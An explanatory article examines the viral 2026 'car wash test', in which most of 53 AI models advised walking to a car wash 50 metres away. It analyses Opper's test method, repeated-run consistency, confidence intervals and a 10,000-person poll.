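# The car wash test: why 42 of 53 AI models advised walking

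## Where the car wash question came from and who tested it

In early 2026, people began asking AI chat assistants, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." The right answer is drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. In February 2026, Opper AI, a company that gives software developers a single point of access to many AI models, put the question to 53 models once each, and 42 answered walk. Felix Wunderlich published the results on Opper's website in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, which also reports a second round in which each model was asked ten times and a comparison with about 10,000 people.

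The question appeals mainly because it needs no specialist knowledge. The stated distance of 50 metres suggests walking, as it would for a trip to a bakery. This distance cue is misleading because the car has to be at the car wash too, which the question doesn't state. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such an unstated condition a "hidden constraint" and gives examples where a mistake would be more serious than an unnecessary walk: a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription, or a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document.

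### From Mastodon to Hacker News

Opper's wording comes from a post on the social network Mastodon by a user named Kévin (@knowmadd), which Li and colleagues date to 15 February 2026. Kévin had tried four assistants, and all of them recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) lists them as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral.

The post then reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where by Jo's count it drew 1,499 points and 943 comments. Many commenters argued that language models cannot infer the prerequisites that people take for granted. Others connected the failure to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how a system reasoning about an action can determine which of the countless unstated facts matter. Commenters also discussed whether models can learn to bridge the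 gap between the loose way people talk and the explicit instructions they would give a machine.

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* sorts the social media responses into two camps: sceptics who took the answers as proof that AI is not so intelligent, and defenders who blamed the question for being unclear. A poster in *Culture War Roundup for the week of February 16, 2026* (2026), a thread on the forum The Motte, described the question as taking Hacker News "by storm" that morning, after going viral on TikTok the night before. The same poster thought the big providers had fixed the answer overnight, at least for the exact English wording. Opper's results make a general fix hard to believe, since its test used that exact wording in English and most models still failed. But Opper did not reach the models the way ordinary users do (more on this below), so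 the providers could still have made a quick change to their consumer apps.

As the question spread, people changed it. MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* quotes a 40-metre version and notes that the distance varied from user to user. IBM's article uses 100 feet. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a research paper from July, keeps the 50 metres but puts driving first, asking whether to "drive or walk". The programmer Ryan Allen published a set of tests using 100 metres, and Jo used the same distance to make the results comparable. Jo suspects that 100 metres makes the question slightly easier, because driving sounds a little less silly.

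Some rewordings change the puzzle more than a different distance does. *The Carwash Test*, an online essay that tried the puzzle on nine AI systems, opens its version with "My car is dirty" and never says that the speaker wants to wash it now. Most readers would infer that, but answering "walk" when no goal is stated is a more forgivable mistake than answering "walk" to Kévin's version, which states the goal first. Failure rates from the different versions should therefore not be combined.

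### Whether the puzzle is older than the Mastodon post

Kévin's Mastodon post may be the origin of the question. Jo traces the question to him, as do Li and colleagues, and nobody seems to have produced an earlier dated copy of the same wording. But *The Car Wash Test*, an essay by someone who met the puzzle in a YouTube clip, traces it to a Reddit thread. The wording there put the car wash 100 metres from the speaker's home and, like the "dirty" version, did not mention wanting to wash a car. The essayist found the thread with help from Google's Gemini assistant and gives no date for it, so it could be a source for the Mastodon post or a later variation on it.

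A second hint comes from a Hacker News comment on felix089's later post about Opper's results, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*. The commenter recalled trying the question on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the day it came out, which was 5 February 2026, ten days before Kévin posted. This is weak evidence because it relies on one person's memory. Kévin's post is probably the earliest dated source for the standard wording and the one that made it famous, but the idea could have been going around for a week or two before.

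### Opper and its interest in the result

Opper's main product is a gateway that lets a developer write code for one service and have each request passed to a chosen model from any company. Opper also offers a "control plane" that logs the requests and replies, plus tools for adding examples and background information to a request. All 53 models in the test ran through this gateway, and Opper's published reasoning texts come from the logs. The Hacker News user felix089, presumably Wunderlich, called Opper "my startup" when posting the results.

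Opper, which ran the test, sells tools that the results help to promote. Wunderlich uses the scores to warn about AI reliability "in production", meaning in software that customers depend on, and presents "context engineering" as a remedy. This is the practice of supplying a model with examples and relevant facts alongside the question, and Opper has tools for it. As support, Wunderlich cites a separate experiment in which a small model, given curated examples through Opper, matched the output of a leading model at 98.6% lower cost. That experiment was about building a software agent. Wunderlich doesn't report trying the remedy on the car wash question, though this would have been easy to do.

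Opper's commercial interest probably gives readers little reason to doubt the counts. The question is public, the data from every run can be downloaded, and a company that resells access to many providers' models has no obvious reason to want one provider to beat another. Opper's interpretation needs more care, because the company has a reason to favor a dramatic headline and the conclusion that choosing a good model is not enough.

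Researchers unconnected to Opper also got "walk" most of the time. Jo, an independent researcher, came to the question by accident when an interview-coaching system called InterviewMate answered "drive" during a routine test session, while every standalone model Jo tried answered "walk". To find out which part of the system's instructions made the difference, Jo ran an experiment that included 20 trials of the question alone on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model answered "walk" in all 20, and it also did so in all ten of Opper's trials.

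Li and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, tested seven models whose internal probabilities they could inspect. They set the distance at 100 metres and phrased the question six ways. Six of the seven models preferred walking on every phrasing. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which leaned towards driving on all six. In Opper's test, the same model answered "drive" in only one of ten calls. The two tests used different distances, phrasings and scoring methods, so neither result refutes the other, but the difference shows how much a model's result can depend on how the question is asked.

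### The dates

Li and colleagues date Opper's post to 19 February 2026, four days after Kévin's post. On 23 February, felix089 announced the results on Hacker News.

It is less clear whether the whole article existed on the 19th. On Hacker News, felix089 explained that the human comparison came about because "people kept saying humans would fail this too". Opper may have published the model results first and added the human results later, or people may have already raised the objection in the original thread and Opper published everything together.

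Opper later edited the page, which now carries an "Update (April 2026)" line advertising AI Roundtable, a newer Opper product in which more than 200 models answer and debate a visitor's question. The headline figures appear unchanged. Both the February announcement and the edited page report that 11 models were right on the first call, five passed consistently, OpenAI's GPT-5 got seven out of ten, and 71.5% of people chose to drive.

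### What it means to ask a model a question

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next. Developers train it to do this on enormous amounts of writing, then train it further to behave like a helpful assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on language models.

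Opper tested the models without a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company running a chat app usually adds before the user's question. It tells the model, for instance, what role to play or how long its answers should be. Opper gave the models the car wash question, required them to choose between "walk" and "drive", and included a field for their reasoning.

Opper sent the question through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules that lets one program send requests to another, rather than typing it into chat windows. An API call is one request and its reply. Opper made 53 calls in the first test and 530 in the second, with no memory carried over from one call to the next.

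Companies sometimes object to tests run through an API. When the fact-checking organisation Full Fact examined chatbots this way, a Google spokesperson complained that the developer channel "isn't representative of how most people use AI". The objection has some merit, because a consumer app may add its own instructions, a web search, or notes about the user from earlier chats, and any of these can change the answer. One commenter under felix089's post got "walk" from Claude Opus 4.6 in the app, then "drive" after switching off the app's memory and removing the biographical details it had stored. But developers building products on a model normally use the API, and Opper was writing for developers. Kévin's four answers and Opper's 53 are therefore evidence about slightly different things, even where the model has the same name.

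Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate thinking before answering. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so a model that has already written "the car must be at the car wash" is much more likely to finish with "drive". Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, pointed out that ChatGPT lets users choose between an "instant" setting and one with longer reasoning, so two people who both say they asked ChatGPT may have run different tests.

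Chance also affects the results, because the same model can give opposite answers to the same prompt. Wunderlich found that some of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responses recommended driving because the car needs to be at the car wash, while others recommended walking because 50 metres takes less than a minute on foot.

This happens because a model does not produce a single next token. It produces a score for every possible one, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws from them, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If z is a token's score and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

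p = exp(z / T) / (the sum of exp(z / T) over all possible tokens).

If a model is choosing only between "drive" and "walk", and "drive" scores higher by 1, it answers "drive" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. Lowering the temperature makes the model pick the higher-scoring answer more often, so a model that scores "walk" higher will give the wrong answer more often.

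Real answers are many tokens long, and a chance choice early on can affect everything after it. An answer that begins with the distance to the car wash tends to keep focusing on it.

Jo set the temperature at 0.7, reasoning that at zero each version of the prompt would tend to always pass or always fail, hiding the differences between versions. Opper left every model on its provider's default settings, as most developers would use them. The 53 models may therefore have run at different temperatures, and each answer in the first test was a single sample.

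## How Opper ran the test and what the 53 models answered

The screenshots that people shared in February 2026 were hard to compare. In *About the AI Roundtable*, a later note on Opper's website, Wunderlich describes them as one-offs, "potentially polluted with user memories and settings", and says people running the same test got different results. The screenshots also left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. So Wunderlich sent one prompt to many models through one gateway, which removed at least the differences between users.

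### What each model received

In the single run, Opper asked each model the car wash question word for word, with no system prompt to warn it about trick questions.

Opper's software uses a schema to define which fields a reply must contain and which values each field may take, in a form a machine can read. In this test, the required fields included the choice and the written reason. According to Opper's documentation page *Structured output*, the gateway checks every reply against the schema, and a call fails with an error if the model can't produce a reply that fits. This doesn't seem to have caused any trouble in the ten-run test, since Opper's data file has a valid choice for all 530 calls and no recorded errors.

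The forced choice makes the answers easy to count but rules out some sensible replies, such as asking where the car is, or recommending walking over to check the queue and then coming back for the car. Some models' reasons included such replies, but only the choice affected the score.

"No system prompt" needs a small qualification, because the schema has to reach the model somehow. In *Introduction to Schema Based Prompting*, Göran Sandahl describes a method Opper favours, which puts the schema and a brief instruction in a system message and only the input in the user's message. Opper can also pass the schema as a separate setting, and Wunderlich doesn't say which method the car wash test used. At least one model could see the format, since Sonar Pro, from the AI search company Perplexity, wrote that "the schema forces 'drive' or 'walk'". The models therefore probably received the question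 plus some technical text about the form of the reply, which gives no hint about cars but is a bit more than a person types into an empty chat window.

The provider defaults that Opper kept also decide whether a model uses its reasoning mode, which can change the answer. Some of the models tested can't have used one. The list includes grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning, and older models such as GPT-4o have no reasoning mode. When a Hacker News commenter called the test rigged because it used "non thinking models", felix089 replied, "These are reasoning / thinking models", which isn't true of all of them.

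The response times also suggest a mixture. In Opper's data file for the single run, GPT-5 took 5.65 seconds to return a 16-word reason, while its successor, GPT-5.2, took 2.33 seconds to return a 36-word one. GPT-5 probably did some hidden thinking first, and GPT-5.2 probably did little or none. Response times also depend on how fast and how busy a provider's servers are, so this is only a hint.

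### Whether the reason came before the choice

Because each token depends on the ones before it, the order of the two fields could affect the result. The reason can influence the choice only if it comes first. OpenAI's *Prompt generation*, a guide for developers, recommends putting the reasoning first and says that conclusions and results "should ALWAYS appear last".

It isn't possible to tell whether Opper's schema put the answer or the reasoning first. Wunderlich mentions a forced choice "with a reasoning field" but doesn't print the schema. The single-run results file lists "answer" before "reasoning" for every model, but the script that saved the replies could have changed the order of the fields.

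Some of the replies look as if the model wrote its choice before its reason. Sonar Pro, for example, chose "drive" but gave arguments for walking until the last clause of its reason, where it switched to driving. A model that had already written "drive" might well do this, but so might a confused model that hadn't chosen yet, so this is weak evidence. The order of the two fields should matter less for a model that produces hidden reasoning before it replies, because that reasoning comes before both fields.

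Each choice came with a written reason, which may or may not describe how the model arrived at that choice.

### The single-run results

The 11 models that answered "drive" came from seven companies.

| Company and model family | Answered "drive" | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 1 of 9 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 1 of 12 | GPT-5 |
| Google (Gemini) | 3 of 8 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro |
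| xAI (Grok) | 2 of 4 | Grok-4, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 2 of 3 | Sonar, Sonar Pro |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 1 of 4 | Kimi K2.5 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 1 of 3 | GLM-5 |
| Meta (Llama) | 0 of 4 | none |
| Mistral | 0 of 3 | none |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 2 | none |
| MiniMax | 0 of 1 | none |

Wunderlich writes that "only one model per provider got it right", which fits Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot and Zhipu but not the other seven companies.

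Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company. The newest Claude, Kimi and GLM models on the list passed, as did both Gemini 3 models. OpenAI is the clearest exception: GPT-5 passed, but the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed. Among Google's older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which is small and cheap, answered "drive", while the newer and more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "walk". Opper first wrote in its summary that all the 2.x Gemini models failed. A commenter on felix089's post noticed the contradiction, and the current version of the page includes the exception.

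The 53 are entries on Opper's gateway, and not all of them are distinct models. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears twice, once under its ordinary name and once with the ending "-eu", which presumably marks a version running on servers in the European Union. Both entries answered "walk", so merging them would change the result from 42 of 53 to 41 of 52. Grok 4.1 Fast also has two entries, one with reasoning mode and one without, but they gave different answers and could be defined as either one model or two.

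The mix of models matters more than the duplicates. OpenAI has twelve entries, including three "mini" and two "nano" versions built to be cheap, while MiniMax has one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, counts as much as Claude Opus 4.6. The headline figure is the share of models in Opper's catalogue that answered "walk" when each was asked once, and a different catalogue would have given a different share. The figure also doesn't measure how likely a typical user was to get a wrong answer, because people use some of these models far more than others.

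The downloadable single-run file omits Claude Opus 4.6. It contains 52 entries, 10 right and 42 wrong, so the article is the only source for that model's single-run pass. There is little reason to doubt the pass, since the model answered "drive" on all ten calls of the later test.

Opper tested models available in February 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. OpenAI's developer documentation now covers GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't let developers switch reasoning off, and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's score of 1 in 12 therefore doesn't show how its current models would answer. The test also omitted some models available at the time, and felix089 confirmed on Hacker News that it didn't include Claude Sonnet 4.6.

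### The reasons the models gave

Wunderlich writes that the wrong answers "were all the same", which is nearly true of their substance. All 42 reasons for walking in the single-run file mention the short distance. Of these, 28 also mention fuel, emissions or the environment, and seven mention exercise or health. Many add that starting and parking the car would take longer than the walk. GPT-5 Mini's three-sentence answer includes most of these points. It describes the car wash as "essentially next door" and adds that walking saves fuel and "gives a tiny bit of exercise". It also lists avoiding the "hassle of moving the car" as an advantage, although the car has to be taken to the car wash.

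These reasons would make sense for an errand that didn't require the car. The stranger replies, many of them from Claude models, acknowledge that the car needs to be at the car wash but still recommend walking. In the single run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the usual points about time, fuel, parking and the environment, then allowed that driving might make sense "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway". It dismissed this decisive fact with "even then you could walk to the facility first". Wunderlich comments that the model "saw the answer and rejected it". That may be what happened, but if the schema put the choice first, the model had already written "walk" by the time it reached the relevant fact.

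In one reply in the ten-run test, Claude Opus 4.5 called it sensible to walk to the car wash and then go on to "driving your car through the wash", without explaining how the car got there. Other replies were more coherent, and suggested walking over to see whether there was a queue, then returning for the car. Five of Claude Opus 4.1's ten replies similarly recommended walking for a first visit to look around, prepare or pay, and most of those five said explicitly that the car has to go to the wash. Someone who followed that advice could end up with a clean car, but the user hadn't asked about a first visit and would still have to drive afterwards.

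Other replies implied that the car would get to the wash even if the user walked. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote in the single run that walking would let the user "easily transport your car to the wash". GPT-5.1, in one of its ten later replies, recommended walking because it saves fuel "while still allowing you to bring the car there easily". Mistral Medium's reply suggested that the car might be easier to position "if you walk it into place". Replies from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast warned that driving would make the car dirtier just before its wash.

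Most of the wrong replies don't mention the connection between the car and the car wash, but a fair number do and still advise walking.

The reasons for driving were usually short. Of the ten correct replies in the single-run file, seven state plainly that the car has to be at the car wash. GPT-5's reply is a single sentence telling the user to drive because the car has to be there to be washed. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave a vaguer reason, calling driving "more convenient" and mentioning the need to transport "cleaning supplies and the car itself".

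Wunderlich's favourite explanation came from GLM-4.7 Flash, which chose "drive" on one call in the ten-run test because walking "would require physically pushing or carrying the car". On another call, it chose "drive" because the user would otherwise have to walk through water and soap.

### Sonar and Sonar Pro

The remaining two correct replies in the file came from Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro. Perplexity's models search the web before they answer and include numbered citations in their reasons. The search results didn't help here. They were pages about the environmental effects of walking and driving, and the replies are mostly about that.

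One recurring argument from those pages is that walking burns calories, the walker replaces them by eating, and producing food takes energy. By the figures the models cite, walking a mile can pollute 1.5 to 2 times as much as driving a fuel-efficient car the same distance. Wunderlich reports that both models answered "drive" for this reason in the single run, and calls it "Right answer, insane reasoning".

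However, the published replies from Sonar and Sonar Pro both reject the food argument for so short a trip. Sonar's reply describes the argument but states that the effect "diminishes greatly for tiny distances" and that the environmental impact of walking 50 metres is negligible compared with that of driving. Its answer is still "drive", with a closing remark that driving "avoids leaving the car unattended and is more convenient". Sonar Pro's reply states that "the environmental edge favors walking", then contradicts this with the claim that "nuanced analyses tilt drive for ultra-short inefficient walks". Neither reply mentions that the car has to be at the car wash.

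When Opper asked again, Sonar answered "walk" on all ten calls. Each time, it raised the food argument and dismissed it for a distance of 50 metres. Wunderlich's summary, "Same reasoning, opposite answer", fairly describes how little the text changed between the two tests. But in both tests Sonar reasoned that food energy hardly matters over 50 metres, which is close to the opposite of what the article attributes to it.

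Wunderlich's account fits Sonar Pro's later replies much better. The model chose "drive" four times out of ten, and all four reasons rely on the food argument, though one is too confused to follow. Another adds at the end, after a calculation about calories, that "walking leaves you without the car at the wash". This is the only time the four reasons mention the decisive fact.

Two of the replies also get the arithmetic wrong. They start from 200 calories per mile and arrive at 10 to 20 calories for the trip, but 50 metres is about 0.03 miles, so the answer should be around 6. Sonar's reason for dismissing the argument is also flawed, because shortening the trip reduces the pollution from walking and driving in the same proportion. If walking pollutes more than driving over a mile, it also pollutes more over 50 metres, ignoring the fuel used to start the engine. In some later replies, Sonar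 makes the better objection that nobody eats more because of a single 50-metre walk.

Opper scored only the choice, so both models count among the 11 that passed the single run. Without them the total would be nine.

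## What ten repeated runs showed about reliability

Sonar's switch from "drive" to "walk" is one reason not to read much into a single call. On Hacker News, felix089 wrote that "a single run doesn't prove much", and Opper asked every model the same question ten more times. Five models answered "drive" in all ten calls, and 33 answered "drive" in none of them.

| Right out of ten | Models | Of these, right in the single run |
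|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Claude Opus 4.6 | all five |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning | both |
| 7 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| 6 | GLM-4.7 | none |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro | Sonar Pro |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (EU entry), Kimi K2 Thinking, MiniMax M2.1 | none |
| 1 | DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | none |
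| 0 | 33 models, including every other Claude, all Llama and Mistral models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Sonar | Sonar |

The single run predicted the ten-run results fairly well. The 11 models that had passed it answered "drive" on 82 of their 110 later calls (75%), compared with 24 of 420 (6%) for the 42 that had failed. A few models did not fit this pattern. Sonar and Sonar Pro did much worse than their single pass suggested, and GLM-4.7, which had failed, was right six times out of ten. Wunderlich calls passes like those of the Sonar models flukes and says GLM-4.7 was "unlucky the first time".

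### Whether the results "got worse"

The share of right answers hardly changed between the single run and the ten-run test. The single run had 11 "drive" answers in 53 calls (21%), and Opper's data file for the ten-run test has 106 in 530 (20%). At the models' ten-run success rates, a single run would produce 10.6 passes on average, so 11 was about what would be expected. Wunderlich introduces the ten-run test with the sentence "The results got worse" because only five of the 11 models that passed the single run were right all ten times.

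The same file also provides ten more single runs if we group every model's first answer, then every model's second, and so on. The number of models answering "drive" in these ten rounds was 11, 11, 12, 9, 9, 13, 9, 7, 12 and 13. If Opper had published one of these rounds instead, it would have reported in its headline that between 40 and 46 of the 53 models advised walking, depending on the round.

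The standard for passing changed between the two tests. A model needed one right answer to pass the single run, but it needs ten to pass the ten-run test as Wunderlich reads it. The data file instead uses a majority vote and labels nine models "Correct". If every model that was right at least once counts, 20 pass, which is an improvement on the single run.

The 11 models that passed the first run fell from 100% to 75% over the ten repeated runs. Some decline was to be expected, because Opper had classed each as a pass on the basis of one correct answer, and some of those answers were lucky. The models that failed the first run included some unlucky ones, and as a group they improved from 0% to 6%. The two changes nearly cancel out, so the overall rate barely changed.

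Running the test ten times per model helped show whether each model was consistent, which a single run could not. Eleven passes out of 53 could come from 11 models that are always right and 42 that are always wrong, or from 53 models that are each right about a fifth of the time. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves more generally that, after one run per task, a set of tasks on which a model's runs always agree can look identical to a set on which its runs are split. If every model had a 20% chance of being right on each run, about six of the 53 would have scored 0/10, and any given model would have had a one-in-ten-million chance of scoring 10/10. Opper found that 33 models scored 0/10 and five scored 10/10.

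So most models weren't guessing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how consistent a model is on a task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of its runs that succeed. The result is 1 if all the runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. By this measure 38 of Opper's 53 models were perfectly consistent, and the small Llama 3.1 8B, wrong ten times, was as consistent as Claude Opus 4.6. When Wunderlich calls the top five "the only reliable AI models", "reliable" means both consistent and right.

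### How much ten runs can tell

Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of answering "drive", and its calls don't influence one another. The probability of exactly k right answers in ten is then

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k calls are the right ones. For a perfect score this reduces to p^10. A model that is right 80% of the time therefore scores 10/10 with probability 0.8^10, or about one time in nine. A model that is right 90% of the time does it about one time in three. Some of Opper's top five could well be models of this kind.

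A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with the observed score. For a 10/10 score, the lower limit is 69%, the rate at which a perfect score would happen only 2.5% of the time. By the same reasoning, 0/10 is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. GPT-5's 7/10 is compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%, and for the two models on 8/10 the range is 44% to 97%.

These limits come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which tends to give intervals that are too wide. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples. Wilson's method raises the 69% limit to 72%, lowers the 31% limit to 28%, and gives GPT-5 a range of 40% to 89%, so the intervals are still wide. The paper warns against the textbook formula based on the central limit theorem (CLT), p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). That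 formula gives an interval of zero width, implying complete certainty, when a model's answers are all right or all wrong, as they were for 38 of the 53 models in Opper's data.

Small gaps in the table may therefore be due to chance. Grok-4 scored 10/10 and GPT-5 scored 7/10. If two equally reliable models made three errors in their 20 combined calls, GPT-5 would still make all three about one time in ten. Opper's catalogue lists Gemini 2.5 Pro under two names, which appear on separate rows because the model scored 4/10 under one and 2/10 under the other. A difference that size is unremarkable when the same model is tested twice.

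More runs would have made the estimates more precise. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) treats 100 runs per question as enough for a stable estimate. For a model that is right half the time, the margin of error is roughly 31 percentage points with ten runs and 10 with a hundred. In a follow-up to Jo's experiment, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a prompt that made it reason in set steps. It answered "drive" in all 20 trials with the car wash at 100 metres, but a true rate as low as 83% could have produced that result. It was also right in all 100 trials of a further test, which raises the lower limit to 96%.

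All of these intervals assume that the calls are independent, which is doubtful for some models. Mistral Large returned the same two sentences all ten times, and eight of Mistral Small's ten replies were identical. The default settings for these models may produce very little randomness, in which case ten calls are not much more informative than one. The calls also don't show how a model would answer if the question were worded slightly differently, because they all used the same text.

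Claude Opus 4.6 also began all ten replies with the same two sentences, which ended in the right answer. Yet one commenter on felix089's post got "drive" in an ordinary chat and "walk" in Incognito Mode, then "drive" in both on a later try. felix089 replied that "the n is only 10, so it could still be different for you". The commenter used Anthropic's app and Opper used the API, so the reports don't contradict each other, but a 10/10 result through the API doesn't guarantee the same result in the app.

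### The 33 models that "never" got it right

Wunderlich sorts the models into three tiers: 33 that never get it right, 15 that sometimes do and five that always do. "Never" is wrong for at least one of the 33. Sonar answered "drive" in the single run, so it was right on one of 11 calls. Its web searches may not have returned the same pages every time. The other 32 were wrong on all 11 calls, but that can't rule out a true success rate of up to about 28% for any one of them.

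Most of the 33 models that scored 0/10 probably answer correctly a few percent of the time at most, so it is fair to say that they almost never get it right under these settings. A model that is right 10% of the time is slightly more likely to score 1/10 than 0/10. If most of the 33 were like that, about as many models would have scored 1/10 as 0/10, but only four models scored 1/10.

Ten wrong answers don't prove that a model can never answer "drive". *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) considers a model that attempts each of many problems a fixed number of times. The success counts give a useful lower limit on the share of problems the model can ever solve but almost no upper limit, because a problem with no successes so far may still have a small chance of one. The same applies when many models answer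 one question repeatedly. At least 21 of Opper's 53 models can answer "drive" under its settings, since 20 did so in the ten-run test and Sonar did so separately. The true number could be as high as 53.

Wunderlich says of the bottom tier that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them", but later in the same article, while arguing for context engineering, says that models "don't fail because they lack the capability". The later statement fits the evidence better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0/10 and is in the bottom tier, also failed all 20 of Jo's trials of the bare question. But it was right in 85% of trials when Jo's prompt made it set out the situation and the task before answering. A Hacker News commenter reported that GPT-5.2, which also scored 0/10, gave ten right answers out of ten with its thinking mode on.

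The border between "sometimes" and "always" is just as uncertain, since a model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten runs right, and land in the top tier, on about a third of attempts. The replies do match Wunderlich's description of the middle tier, in which two lines of thought compete and either may win on a given call. All seven of GPT-5's right answers mention that the car has to be at the car wash, while its three wrong answers discuss only speed, convenience and fuel. Wunderlich's description of the top tier, that reasoning about the context "consistently overrides the heuristic", is less well supported, because Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite mostly justified its ten right answers by convenience.

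### From one question to business software

Wunderlich calls the middle tier "the most dangerous category for production AI", because such a model can pass an evaluation and then fail once customers depend on it. This is right as far as testing goes. A developer who tries a case once will catch a model that always gets it wrong, but will approve a model with an 80% success rate four times out of five. Trying the case ten times and requiring ten right answers would catch the second model about eight times in nine.

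This only works if somebody thought to test the case. Otherwise, a model that is always wrong does more damage than one that is sometimes wrong, because it fails every customer who asks. Intermittent errors are also easier to fix. Asking three times and taking the majority answer raises a model's accuracy from 80% to about 90%, but it doesn't help a model at 0%, and it lowers a model at 40% to 35%.

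How much unreliability matters depends on who checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish software that helps a person, who reviews its work before it takes effect, from software that acts alone. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. This supports Wunderlich's general worry. Their method also suggests that a reliability test needs many tasks and varied wording as well as repeated runs. They ran each task only five times, but they used 165 tasks from one benchmark and 26 from another, and reworded the instructions.

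Opper tested the models on only one question, so the results don't show how often they would fail at other work. Wunderlich writes of the two models that scored 8/10 that, in production, "1 in 5 API calls returns the wrong answer". That would be true if users asked only the car wash question. The question became famous because popular assistants got it wrong, so error rates on it are likely to be higher than on most other one-step questions. Wunderlich also asks how models that can't reliably handle it will cope with "actual business logic" and "multi-step workflows". That concern is reasonable because errors compound. If each step of a ten-step process is right 99% of the time, the whole process is right only about 90% of the time. But the car wash results can't be used to work out how often a model would get each step right.

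Repeating the question more often wouldn't supply it either. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, split the uncertainty in a model's score into two parts. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the score is

(σ² + w/R) / N,

where σ² is how much the model's success rate varies from problem to problem and w is the average noise between runs of the same problem. More runs shrink only the w term. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each with each of two prompts, and on average a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. With so little disagreement between runs, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%.

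Opper's test has only one question (N = 1), so repeating it leaves all of σ² in place, and σ² can't be estimated from a single question. Zhou and colleagues advise running each problem two or three times in a pilot and using the rest of the budget for more problems. With the same 530 calls, Opper could have asked each of the 53 models five questions, twice each.

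## How 10,000 people answered, and whether the question is fair

To check the common reply that humans would fail the question too, Wunderlich turned to Rapidata, a company that sells quick human judgments to AI developers. It gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich had expected a far higher figure. The article opens with the claim that "any human instinctively knows you must drive", but about 2,850 people in Opper's poll picked "walk".

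### Who the respondents were

Rapidata recruits respondents through advertising slots in phone apps. According to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*, people using apps such as Duolingo or Candy Crush can either watch an advert or spend a few seconds on an unpaid task, and 50% to 60% choose the task. Teikari (2026), in *Rapidata vs. Prolific*, an article on Rapidata's own website, argues that unpaid volunteers have less incentive to cheat. That may be true, but people who want to get back to a game have a good reason to answer quickly without thinking.

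The method is cheap and fast. Rapidata advertises prices from $4 per 1,000 responses, so a poll of this size would cost about $40 at the lowest rate. In Teikari's experiment, 15,000 answers arrived in about two minutes.

Wunderlich doesn't report the 10,000 people's countries or languages. Rapidata may be able to supply a breakdown, since its documentation shows a country, a language and a reliability score attached to each answer. But the records may have gaps. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026) analysed Rapidata votes on images, and about half had no information about the voter.

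An earlier Rapidata project gives some idea of who might have answered. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) collected votes on AI-generated images from 144,292 people in 145 countries. Its sample had a larger share of young people and people from Africa than the world's population, and a smaller share of people from Asia and North America. Rapidata's customers can restrict a task to particular countries or languages, and Wunderlich doesn't say whether Opper did.

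Language matters more for a worded puzzle than for a choice between two pictures. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen translated their tasks into the language of each person's phone. Wunderlich writes that Rapidata ran "the exact same question", which could mean that everybody saw it in English, in which case some respondents may not have understood it well. If Rapidata translated it, some people read a version that made the need for the car more or less obvious than the English does.

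Respondents probably had time to read the 18-word car wash question once, but little reason to reread it. According to its documentation, Rapidata gives people 25 seconds to finish all the tasks in a session. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen also describe a five-second penalty for answering faster than a set minimum. If these general rules applied, Wunderlich's description of respondents as having "two buttons and no time to think" is an exaggeration.

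### Sampling error and careless clicks

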